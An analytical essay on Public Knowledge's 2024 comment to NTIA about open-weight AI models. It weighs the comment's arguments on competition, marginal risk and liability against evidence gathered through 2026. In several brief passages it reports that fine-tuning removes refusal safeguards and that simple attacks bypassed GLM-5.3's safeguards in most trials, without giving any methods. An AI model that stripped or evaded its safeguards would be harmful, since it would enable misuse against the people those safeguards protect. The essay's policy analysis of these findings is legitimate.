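# Public Knowledge's 2024 comment to NTIA on open-weight foundation models

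## The federal consultation and the organisation that answered it

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, asked the public what, if anything, the government should do about such models. The NTIA had to report to the president by that summer. Public Knowledge, a consumer-technology group in Washington, submitted a 20-page comment on 27 March, the deadline.

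*Comments of Public Knowledge* (Garcia, Bergmayer and Phillips, 2024) argued that open-weight models lower barriers for new competitors, and that officials should weigh the risks of these models against those of closed ones. It also proposed lighter liability for open models that pass a safety certification. In July 2024 NTIA reported that it had too little evidence to justify restricting model weights at that time.

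### What a release of weights allows

The consultation concerned foundation models, which are large models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The model behind ChatGPT is closed, meaning that its developer, OpenAI, keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through an app or a paid interface. By early 2024, other developers were letting the public obtain their large models. NTIA's notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, named Google, Meta, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI as sources of such models.

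The *Background* chapter of NTIA's July 2024 report explains that once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can alter the model. They can fine-tune it, which means training it further on new data, such as text in a language that the original training covered poorly. They can also shrink it by storing its weights at lower precision or deleting some of them, or merge several models into one. All of this takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch.

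Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, and whoever removes them can share the altered copy. Closed models' safeguards can fail too, because users find wordings that get round them and some developers offer fine-tuning through their own interfaces. NTIA nevertheless judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall.

Anyone with the weights can also run the model on their own hardware or on rented machines, so a hospital or a bank can use it without sending confidential data to the developer. But the developer can no longer see what people do with the model or cut off a user who misuses it. Access to the weights also lets auditors mount stronger test attacks and interpret the model more thoroughly than they could from its answers alone, according to research by Stephen Casper and colleagues. *Openness and Transparency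 in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a joint letter to the Secretary of Commerce that Public Knowledge signed, cites this research.

A developer cannot, in practice, reverse a release. It can take the files down from a hosting site such as Hugging Face, but everyone who has already downloaded them has a working copy and can share it. Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another, so no single party controls the distribution. However, NTIA noted that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can at least be served with legal demands.

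Weights are also only one component of an AI system. A developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data and code, or share the weights only with vetted researchers. "Open" therefore covers a range of practices, and NTIA had to ask how to define the word before it could ask what to do.

### The order, the agency and its questions

Section 4.6 of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set the consultation going. Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to consult the public and report back on "dual-use foundation models" whose weights are widely available. The report had to cover benefits, risks and implications, and to recommend policy. Section 4.6 mentions substantial benefits to innovation and, in the same sentence, substantial security risks, with the removal of safeguards as its example.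 (President Donald Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records.)

The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has several conditions, and a model must meet them all:

- It has trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision, which means learning from raw data without human labels, for instance by predicting the next word.
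- It contains at least tens of billions of parameters, the numerical values that include the weights.
- It is applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It performs very well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety.

The text gives three examples of such tasks: substantially helping non-experts make or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws; and evading human control through deception.

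A model meets the definition even if its developer ships it with safeguards against these uses. This matters for open weights because a user who holds the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. The definition gives no exact parameter count and no test of what makes a modification easy. Section 4.6 itself placed no duty on any developer. A separate provision of the order required companies to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold that applied until the Secretary of Commerce set other criteria.

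NTIA could not have imposed one either. The agency is part of the Department of Commerce and has the main legal responsibility for advising the president on telecommunications and information policy. The Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023), responding to an earlier NTIA consultation on AI, had pointed out that the agency cannot make binding rules. NTIA's advice could still have influenced regulation, because another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security, handles export controls. The bureau's head, Alan Estevez, said in December 2023 that his staff were discussing large language models. *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* argued against broad export controls on weights before the bureau had proposed any.

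NTIA published its request for comment on 26 February 2024. The advance text, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, allowed 30 days for replies, a short time for nine numbered questions, most of them in several parts. NTIA asked whether the definition of "widely available" should depend on how many people hold the weights, and offered 10,000 entities and a million as possible thresholds. It also asked for estimates of how long open models take to match closed ones, and for a comparison of the risks of open models with those of closed models, other software and other sources of information. The questions on benefits covered competition, research, safety and equity.

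NTIA also asked technical and legal questions, including which evaluations can reveal the risks of releasing a given model, whether anyone can regain control of weights already in circulation and at what cost, and how licence terms affect competition. Its questions about policy tools included what hosting sites should do about models that fail safety standards and whether computing power would remain a useful threshold for regulation.

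NTIA raised competition more than once in the consultation, so a group that wanted to discuss market power could do so within its scope. In its Federal Register notice, the agency suggested that open weights could promote competition in downstream markets, the markets for products built on foundation models, by letting smaller firms adjust models made by large developers. Section 5.3 of the executive order also told agencies working on AI to use their powers to promote competition.

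NTIA received 332 written comments (NTIA, 2024), far fewer than the 1,447 or so it had received the year before in its consultation on the broader subject of AI accountability (NTIA, 2023).

### Public Knowledge

Public Knowledge's *Mission Statement* commits the group to free expression, an open internet, and affordable access to communications tools and creative works. The group works on issues including broadband access, net neutrality (the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike), radio spectrum and the regulation of online platforms. It works largely through filings, letters and testimony. Public Knowledge has written to the Senate Judiciary Committee about the American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a bill aimed at the largest platforms, and Charlotte Slaiman testified for the group before the same committee on big data's threat to competition. It also joined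 a letter supporting the confirmation of Alan Davidson, who headed NTIA as Assistant Secretary of Commerce during the consultation.

Charitable foundations supply most of Public Knowledge's revenue. The Ford Foundation, for example, approved a general-support grant of $500,000 in March 2022. Technology companies also contribute, though Public Knowledge limits any one corporation to 10 per cent of its annual budget. Public Knowledge's *2023 Annual Giving From Major Supporters & Sponsors* (2025) lists Google, Meta and Microsoft as contributors of $100,000 or more. The list for 2024, the year of the filing, includes all three again at that level, along with OpenAI, which was not on the 2023 list.

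The donor lists do not show whether this money influenced the filing, since they give bands instead of exact sums and no dates within the year. The donors' interests differed, however. Meta and Google had released open models, while OpenAI had built its business on closed ones, and the filing asked for heavier responsibilities on closed systems. Public Knowledge openly says that it works with companies when their profit goal coincides with its own policy goals, and that it opposes the same companies on other issues.

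Nicholas Garcia, John Bergmayer and Elise Phillips wrote the filing. Garcia had also written the group's comment to NTIA's accountability consultation in June 2023, when he was a policy counsel there, and that comment explains much of the later one. Garcia (2023), in *Comments of Public Knowledge*, drew on two strands of the group's previous work. A 2018 paper by Ryan Clough had proposed a federal authority with expertise in AI, chiefly to support existing regulators and build technical knowledge inside government. Harold Feld's *The Case for the Digital Platform Act* (2019) was part of a long campaign for a regulator dedicated to online platforms.

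Garcia connected the two through market power. The big platforms already acted as gatekeepers in search, social media, e-commerce, app stores and messaging. They also owned cloud computing businesses and vast stores of consumer data, so they were well placed to become powerful in AI too. He argued that dealing with the platforms' existing power would help keep the new field open. He also suggested that government could fund a shared research resource offering computing power and data to researchers and students, and could consider a "public option", AI systems that the public sector would own and run as a competitive alternative to private ones.

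The 2023 comment had no section on open weights, although Garcia listed open access alongside competition among the aims of policy. A downloadable model from a private developer gives newcomers some of what Garcia had wanted government to provide, because they can build on a capable system without owning a data centre. The 2024 filing therefore treats open weights as a matter of who gets to compete and take part, while much of the wider debate treated them as a security problem.

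Both comments also favour a central AI regulator working beside the existing sector regulators. They are harder to reconcile on certification. In 2023 Garcia warned that certifications and audits should not exist simply to reward good actors and needed enforceable rules behind them. The 2024 filing proposes lighter liability as a reward for voluntary certification, but also stricter liability for open-model developers who decline it.

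### Marginal risk and the plan of the filing

Marginal risk is the risk that open weights add beyond what closed models and existing technologies already pose. Suppose somebody wants to fake a photograph of a politician taking a bribe. They could already do it in Photoshop, or perhaps with a closed image generator, so only the harm that an open model adds counts toward its marginal risk. It might add some by being cheaper or faster to use, or by producing a picture that a closed service would have refused to make. If it makes no such difference, the marginal risk is zero, even if the picture is very harmful.

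In the joint letter, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*, 23 organisations and 24 academics had urged this test on the Secretary of Commerce on 25 March 2024, two days before Public Knowledge filed. The signatories included Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, lead author of the research paper on which the letter relied for the idea. They accepted that openness may make risks worse in some situations. NTIA adopted the same basic comparison in its report, but warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

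Garcia and colleagues divided their comment into four parts and labelled some headings with the numbers of the NTIA questions they were answering. In the first part, on definitions, they dispute whether "dual-use foundation model" is a useful category for regulation and ask what openness should mean for an AI system. The next part, on marginal risks, is about a page long, much of which restates the joint letter. The part on benefits takes about four pages and covers competition, innovation, and safety and accountability. The longest part, on policy, covers how to design regulation, how to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users, and product liability. No heading is labelled with question 5, in which NTIA asked about model evaluations, technical safeguards and the chances of regaining control over weights after release.

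## The argument that open models help competition

The filing's competition argument begins with the computing power needed to train a leading model from scratch, which only a few companies have. Garcia and colleagues see data as a further barrier, because large technology firms can train on the extensive information they hold about their users, which outsiders often cannot get. A newcomer may therefore need a special arrangement with a cloud provider before it can train anything.

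Released weights help competition because newcomers can download a model that someone else has already paid to pre-train. Pre-training is the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Newcomers can then spend their own money on fine-tuning and on the product. This lets more rivals enter the market and weakens dominant firms' power as gatekeepers to decide who reaches customers and on what terms. Established firms also benefit because they can use and improve the same shared models.

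If a startup that sells software for drafting immigration paperwork builds on a closed model, the model's developer can raise the price, change the model or launch a competing product. Open weights would let the startup keep the version it has and move to another host.

Garcia and colleagues also argue that large companies pursue the biggest opportunities and neglect smaller groups of customers, even profitable ones. Open models are cheaper and easier to adapt, so people in those groups could build what they need themselves. The filing gives no example, but Stanford HAI (2024), a comment to NTIA by a group of academics and developers, cites Typhoon, a family of language models for Thai.

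Public Knowledge says that closed systems further entrench incumbents, the firms that already hold a strong position in a market. In its policy section, it adds that large firms can cope with unclear rules, or even exploit them, while small developers cannot. It does not separately argue that restricting weights would protect incumbents, but that conclusion follows from its earlier points. If open weights lower the barriers to entry, a restriction puts some of those barriers back. Stanford HAI made the point explicitly, warning that heavier burdens on open developers would probably concentrate economic power in a few developers of closed models.

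### The Bell patents

The filing's main historical evidence is the 1956 consent decree that settled a seven-year antitrust suit against the Bell System, which dominated American telephony. The decree barred Bell from entering any industry other than telecommunications and made it license all its existing patents free of charge. There were 7,820 of these, or 1.3 per cent of all unexpired US patents. More than half were mainly useful outside telecommunications, because Bell Labs had worked on military technology and basic science during and after the Second World War.

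In *How antitrust enforcement can spur innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) measured how other inventors used Bell's patents. A new patent cites the older patents it builds on, so the economists counted how often other companies' patents cited Bell's. They compared Bell's patents with exactly matched patents that did not belong to Bell (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020, the journal version of the study). Over the first five years, the decree raised follow-on innovation by 17 per cent, or about 1,000 citations. Young companies, small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase.

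This partly supports Public Knowledge. Free access to an incumbent's technology helped newcomers, and Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, credited the lawsuit with letting the commercial semiconductor industry get started. But almost all of the gain came from patents unrelated to telecommunications, the industry the government had sued to open up.

Watzinger and colleagues explain that rivals could use Bell's inventions for free but had almost no one to sell telephone equipment to. Bell's operating companies bought their equipment from Bell's own manufacturer, Western Electric, and refused to connect any telephone made by another company. In other industries, Bell did not control the customers, and the decree barred it from competing.

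In footnote 9, Public Knowledge cites the economists' own summary and concedes that compulsory licensing does not work where a dominant firm has other ways to shut rivals out. In the main text, it says only that the Bell patents were not the sole counterweight to gatekeeper power, then compares open weights to those patents without considering whether dominant AI firms have other ways to shut rivals out.

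Much of the AI market resembles the telecommunications side of the Bell case. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent out the computers that other companies run their models on, and also sell their own models and applications. No decree keeps them out of neighbouring markets. If the Bell pattern holds, open weights should help competition most in fields where these firms don't control access to customers, such as specialist software for laboratories or courts. They should be much less help to a company that wants to sell a general-purpose assistant in competition with Google's.

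The comparison with the Bell decree is imperfect. A newcomer can use open weights faster than a patent licence, because weights are a working product and a licence only gives permission to build something. But the decree forced Bell to open its whole patent portfolio, while a developer of open models chooses which ones to release.

### The value of open-source software

Garcia and colleagues discuss innovation more broadly using the example of open-source software, whose code anyone may use and change. They credit it with more than $8 trillion in value and say that it "constitutes 96% of commercial software".

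The dollar figure comes from *The Value of Open Source Software*, a January 2024 working paper by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou. The paper estimates replacement cost in two ways. Rewriting the most widely used open-source packages once would cost $4.15 billion, while having every company that uses a package write its own copy would cost $8.8 trillion. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the paper's finding that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software as they do now if open source did not exist.

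The $8.8 trillion figure is more than 2,000 times the smaller one because it assumes that companies would all do the same work separately. In practice, somebody would write the missing package and sell it to the rest. Open source clearly saves businesses a lot of money, but $8.8 trillion is closer to an upper limit than a forecast of what they would pay without it, and neither figure measures competition.

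The filing's 96 per cent figure is a misreading of its source. According to the footnote, the software company Synopsys analysed 1,067 commercial codebases and found that 96 per cent contained some open-source code. A program with one small open-source library counts the same as one made almost entirely of open-source code. The finding shows that open source is used almost everywhere, which would have been enough for the argument.

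The Harvard paper also found that about 5 per cent of the developers produced 96 per cent of the value to users, as Heise's *Harvard study* reported. Although a great many companies benefited from open code, this concentration fits less well with the filing's hope that openness will bring in many new voices. Improvements are also harder to share with bare weights than with open-source code. When a programmer fixes a bug in an open-source project, the next version can include the fix for everyone. The filing itself likens bare weights to freeware, finished programs given away without their source code.

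### Who owns the computers

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West had criticized the comparison with software the year before. Their paper *Open (For Business)*, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023), argues that AI differs from traditional software because it depends on scarce, expensive resources that a few large companies hold. People were applying the promises of the open-source movement to a technology with different economics. In the 1990s, anyone with a laptop could contribute to an open-source program, but a model with open weights still needs costly chips to train and, if many people use it, to run.

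Two supporters of openness also took up this criticism in comments they filed with NTIA on the same day as Public Knowledge. Stanford HAI expected open models to increase competition in downstream markets but thought them unlikely to reduce concentration upstream, among suppliers of computing power and specialised hardware. It also noted that most downstream developers rely on a few open models, which limits how different their products can be.

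The American Civil Liberties Union and three other advocacy groups pointed out in the other comment (ACLU, 2024) that most AI companies have to use one of a handful of commercial clouds, and that each major cloud company was developing its own closed models. The cloud companies did host open models, but no rule required them to. They could also make a competitor's model slower to set up or more expensive to run than their own, a practice known as self-preferencing. This would be similar to Bell's refusal to connect other makers' telephones.

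The ACLU also drew on a warning from Widder and co-authors that a large developer can release its models while it benefits from other people's improvements, then stop once it has gained enough, knowing that smaller developers lack the resources to carry on alone. Something like this has since happened at Meta, whose Llama models were for years the best-known open-weight family. In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, which the research group Epoch AI lists as available only through an interface. Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has released some of its Qwen models and kept others, including Qwen3-Max, closed.

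Public Knowledge has a fair answer to the warning about timing. Meta cannot recall the Llama models that people have already downloaded, and a startup that needs a newer model can switch to another developer's open model. This works as long as several developers keep releasing good open models, so it supports having many suppliers, which Public Knowledge already favors.

The filing's position is weaker on the cloud companies. Weights are portable, so a customer can leave a host that treats it badly, but only for another host with enough chips. Some users can avoid the clouds altogether by running small models on consumer hardware, and the filing predicted growing demand for these. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a digest of the group's research, reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics chip match the best models from a year or less earlier. Running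 such a model locally helps a clinic that wants to summarise its notes, but not a company that has to serve a million customers at once.

The filing proposes public computing power and commercially available stores of data as a remedy. It covers them in one sentence, without a budget, a size or rules about who would qualify, and adds that developers could also open up their models and interfaces. The ACLU made a similar request and tied it to an existing plan, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which a federal task force had set out in 2023. A public resource of this kind would help people train and study models, but it would do little for a business that struggles with the price of running a model every day or depends on a competitor's platform. The online platform regulator that Public Knowledge has long campaigned for would be more relevant to that dependence because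 it could forbid self-preferencing, but the filing's competition pages do not mention it.

### Open models in the market since 2024

The competitive pressure open models put on closed ones depends partly on how good the open models are. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by an average of three months on an index that combines many tests. In May 2026, it put the lag at four months and the average difference in score at 8 points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

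Other measurements give longer gaps. In October 2026 Epoch AI found open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, and the UK's AI Security Institute had found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. One likely reason is that some developers tune their models to the public tests, or train on data that the questions have leaked into. If so, the shorter estimates understate the gap.

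Even a ten-month lag is not long for many buyers. The immigration startup only needs a model that drafts reliably, and last year's best may be good enough. Customers who want the strongest coding agent available will still pay for a closed one.

The makers of the best open models have changed since the filing. In March 2024 Stanford HAI called the United States a global leader in the field. By May 2026 the top open model in Epoch AI's table was Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI. It scored 151.6, compared with 159.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and 140.8 for OpenAI's open model, gpt-oss-120b. In July Moonshot released Kimi K3, which it said rivalled the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Public Knowledge had imagined openness extending competition within the United States, with small American firms challenging large ones. An American startup can build on a Chinese model, but only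 as long as the US government allows it.

Use is harder to measure than capability, because people can run a downloaded model privately without being counted. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the change is recent. They claim, surely too strongly, that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese open model that caused a stir in January 2025. By contrast, they judge Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks behind Anthropic's growth. They put Anthropic's annualised revenue at more than $65 billion, which also shows how much customers were still willing to pay for closed models.

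The clearest price evidence for this argument is the gap between what open and closed models of similar quality cost. Epoch AI calculated in January 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at one-thirtieth of the cost. *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (Shepard, 2026) describes Chinese open models as usually weaker than the leading American ones but able to undercut them. Customers who switch save money immediately. However, the price gap cannot establish whether open models have also made closed developers cut their own prices, because chips and training methods were improving at the same time.

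Moonshot's experience over the summer also illustrates the critics' point about computing. *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news service Yicai, reports that K3 cost a fraction as much to run as the top American models. Yet on 19 July, days after the launch, Yicai reported that Moonshot had stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions because it was short of computing power.

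### The 2026 industry letter

On 24 July 2026, a week after K3 appeared, a group of technology companies published an open letter in favour of open weights while officials in Washington were discussing a crackdown on Chinese AI. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft shepherded the letter, and interprets it as an attempt to prevent American limits on open models.

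The launch version of the letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signatories. They included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell and Palantir, the startup investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, and non-profit organisations such as Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Google and Amazon were not on the original list but soon joined. By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the same letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), listed more than 270 signatories, still without Anthropic.

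Much of the letter is similar to Public Knowledge's argument. It argues that startups and universities can build on an advanced model without training one, that open weights keep customers from being locked in to one provider, and that competition spreads the gains of AI more widely. It also calls for shared datasets and more computing power for startups and researchers. But the three big cloud companies and the leading seller of AI chips all signed it, which suggests that open weights don't threaten the gatekeepers in general.

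Business interests explain much of Big Tech's support for open-weight models. A company gains when products used alongside its own become cheaper. Every model that someone downloads and runs needs chips and a data centre, so for those who sell them, as Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) put it, "the more models the merrier". Nvidia had announced in March that it would spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models and related work. 吕 sees this as a way to make Nvidia's hardware the industry standard. On the same account, Microsoft was hedging, since it was OpenAI's largest shareholder but could also earn money by hosting open models on its Azure cloud. Meta could use free models to undercut its closed rivals' prices.

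Developers of closed models have the opposite interest, since good free models put pressure on their margins. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. However, OpenAI signed within days, which suggests that firms gave up little by signing and that a signature reveals less about a firm's interests than reporters first assumed. Anthropic also had a different kind of stated reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke their weights.

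The filing treats "Big Tech" as a single bloc of incumbents, but the letter shows why that is too simple. Open weights can hurt a company that depends on selling access to models and help one that rents out computers, and Google and Microsoft do both. A startup may get a cheaper model but still pay the same cloud company to run it. The letter says there will be more competition in chips and cloud services too, but it doesn't propose requiring cloud companies to host competitors' models on fair terms.

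## What the filing said about openness, risk and liability

The executive order treated a small number of powerful foundation models as the best targets for regulation. Public Knowledge questioned this before discussing open weights. Garcia and colleagues doubted that "foundation model" would remain a useful category for regulators and thought "dual-use" was the wrong word for most of the models in that category.

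### Doubts about the category

In early 2024, foundation models were very large, expensive to train, good at many tasks and easy to adapt. Garcia and colleagues warned that future models might not have all of these features. Small models were beginning to rival the largest ones, and more people wanted models that could run on their own devices. Foundation models might also become so common that regulators could no longer monitor only a handful of developers.

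Small models have improved much as Public Knowledge expected, but the largest ones have stayed ahead. Running and fine-tuning the biggest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, according to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai. So a rule aimed at the leading models would so far have reached them.

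Garcia and colleagues objected to the term "dual-use" for general language models. They called these models general-purpose and compared them to email, which also has dangerous uses. A system built to write patches for software flaws needs nearly the same skills as one built to exploit them, so its developer probably understands security and can plan for the danger. But nobody has to design a general language model for hacking, because the ability comes with its broad skill in human language and code.

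Public Knowledge cited the writer Cory Doctorow, who argued that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program except the forbidden ones, and that the nearest thing is a computer with spyware on it. The group feared that very strict rules for AI would have a similar result, harming users' privacy and free speech.

The distinction explains why it is hard to remove a dangerous skill and keep the useful ones, but it does not make the skill less dangerous. Withers (2024), in *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, written for the Center for a New American Security, pointed out that the best coding models were either the most capable general-purpose models or derived from them. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, general-purpose models are the ones to monitor, whatever their developers intended them for.

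### Degrees of openness

Since Public Knowledge regarded bare weights as little better than freeware, it wanted the developers of a truly open system to publish much more:

- documentation of the model's architecture, and a model card, which is a short summary of how the developer trained the model and what its limits are
- the code for preparing data, training, testing and running the model, ideally under a permissive licence
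- the training and test data, or at least detailed information about them.

Garcia and colleagues considered the training data perhaps the most important item. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), which they cite on marginal risk, helps explain why. Without the training data, outsiders cannot trace the source of a model's biases or tell whether the model scored well on a test because the questions were in that data.

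Public Knowledge wanted policy to reward each step towards openness. It proposed that developers of closed systems take on extra duties and face more oversight, since they avoided public scrutiny and captured more of the commercial value. The United States had no binding safety or testing standards for closed models at the time, so Garcia and colleagues saw openness as the only route to publicly accountable transparency.

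This is a good argument about accountability, but it is less useful for the question NTIA asked. Someone who wants to misuse a model needs the weights, not the model card. A fully documented model therefore carries much the same risk of misuse as one released as weights alone, though it is far easier to audit.

Garcia and colleagues also expected openness to make AI more secure, as it often does with software, because many people can look for faults and fix them. Withers agreed that open code helps people find and fix bugs that attackers could exploit. But with a powerful model, the operator may be the attacker, and open weights make it easier for them to remove the safeguards. Volunteers also can't read through a model's billions of numbers and correct the faulty ones, as they can with lines of code.

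### The marginal-risk argument

The filing's page on risk relies heavily on the joint letter to the Secretary of Commerce, *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society*. Mozilla and the Center for Democracy and Technology drafted the letter, according to Open Source Initiative's *Compelling responses to NTIA's AI Open Model Weights RFC*. The signatories asked for evidence of marginal risk and recommended narrow remedies, such as enforcing civil rights and unfair trade law against particular harms. They also wanted better measures of risk than the computing power used in training, and warned that courts might treat controls on publishing weights as a restriction on scientific speech.

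Public Knowledge took its one worked example, disinformation, from the letter, along with the comparison to Photoshop and closed models. The letter also says in a footnote that the cost of making false content is not what limits disinformation campaigns. If that is right, making the content more cheaply would change little.

Disinformation is an easy case for the filing, because people can already produce most of it with existing tools. Garcia and colleagues do not work through a biological or cyber case, though the executive order named both kinds of danger. They also use "marginal" in two senses. They first use it correctly, for the risk that open models add. A page later they write that open models "generally present only marginal risks compared to closed systems", as if the word meant small. An added risk can be large, and the filing does not show that it is usually small.

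Kapoor and colleagues used a more careful method with six steps: name the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily new defences could counter it, and state the assumptions. They applied it to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They stressed that the gaps left those studies insufficient to show an added risk but did not make them wrong.

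In its analysis of two cases, the paper rated the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws but considerable for sexual images of real people made without consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person and had already caused harm. Garcia and colleagues cite the paper but mention neither result, though the second shows that their preferred test can count against open models.

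Kapoor and colleagues also said that their method cannot be used to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, and it leaves out dangers nobody has thought of yet.

### The case for restricting weights

Other groups told NTIA that some models should never be downloadable. The Center for AI Policy (CAIP), an advocacy group, wanted to prevent the release of weights for high-risk models. Its *NTIA Comment on Foundation Models With Open Weights* (2024) also called for better forecasts of when highly capable AI might arrive.

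The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, gave a fuller argument. MIRI (2024) thought that current models probably could not cause a catastrophe and saw a case for making them more open, but it worried about later models. It argued that no test could rule out a dangerous ability, because users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model after its release. If such an ability were discovered then, the developer could not enforce safeguards or recall the weights. MIRI concluded that developers should release weights only when they can be confident that no significant harm will follow.

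Withers added a national-security concern. American export controls limited China's access to the chips needed to train the largest models, but a Chinese laboratory could download the weights of a model it could not have trained. That concern is weaker now, at least in its original form, because Chinese companies make the best open models.

MIRI and Public Knowledge disagreed mostly about what to do when evidence is missing. Public Knowledge wanted clear evidence of added risk before the government restricted anything, while MIRI wanted confidence in a model's safety before its developer released it. In 2024 neither kind of evidence was available for the most serious dangers, so Public Knowledge's rule would have allowed releases and MIRI's would have blocked them. Public Knowledge's rule would do harm if even one of the feared dangers arrived, because a developer cannot undo a release. MIRI's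 would do harm if most of them never arrived, though a government could later lift the restriction.

### Evidence since 2024

OpenAI ran one of the most direct tests in August 2025, before it released its open model gpt-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biological and cyber tasks, as a well-equipped attacker might. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that this version still did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, which was below the company's "High" capability level for biological risk. OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring result, but it was right to compare the most dangerous version of the open model with what was already available.

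Results for cyberattacks have since become less reassuring. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the open model GLM-5.2 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model got as far as a leading closed model released less than seven months earlier. The simulation had no active defenders, so it probably overstates what either model could do against a well-protected company, but safeguards barely hindered the testers.

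In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic examined its successor in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In simulated tests, they found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. They concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though it could also help defenders. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from this conclusion, but AISI has no such stake and had seen similarly weak safeguards in earlier open models.

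Comparing only the capabilities of open and closed models would miss some marginal risk. An open model that merely matches an older closed one can still add risk, because the closed one came with safeguards and a developer who could ban abusive users.

It is harder to say how much damage open models have added. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who supports them, had argued that an open release of Claude Mythos, the model Anthropic restricted in April 2026 because of its hacking ability, would have sped up existing trouble without creating a new kind. A wave of disclosures of critical software flaws, which people called "Black October", followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted that he was nervous about it. He noted that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The number of disclosures also doesn't show how much open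 models contributed, since closed models find flaws too. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 flaws.

Kapoor and colleagues rated this risk low because they assumed that defenders would keep access to better tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. The first assumption still holds, but AISI's results suggest that defenders are only a few months ahead. The second is now in serious doubt. The 2024 rating was reasonable at the time, but it is no longer safe to rely on.

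The evidence on biology is thinner. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models now outperform PhD-level experts on some written and laboratory troubleshooting tasks, and open models are four to eight months behind closed ones. These findings suggest that open models will soon have similar knowledge, if they don't already. They do not show how much that knowledge would help an untrained person cause harm.

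Marginal risk has nevertheless become a standard test, and Tse and colleagues use it to decide how much checking a model needs. They also cite a warning in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases. If officials compare each new model only with those already available, every release may look acceptable while the total risk keeps growing. Public Knowledge's version of the test has no protection against this.

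### Rules and responsibilities

Garcia and colleagues wanted rules to be clear, scalable and flexible. Clear rules help people who cannot afford lawyers. Scalable rules are lighter for a hobbyist than for a large company, and take into account whether the work is commercial, how much computing power the developer has and how many users the deploying company serves. Flexible rules can change with the technology. They wanted existing regulators to handle the harms in their own sectors and a central AI body to watch the field as a whole.

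Public Knowledge argued that responsibility for a harm should fall on whoever can best prevent it. A developer is often best placed to deal with a bias built into the model. A deployer, such as a hospital that uses the model with patients, knows the setting and should check that the model is safe and lawful there. The group also argued that a company that can afford to deploy a complex model commercially should be able to afford the checks. For some misuse of general-purpose models, however, neither developers nor deployers can do much without restricting everyone else, and legal action should target the person who misuses the model.

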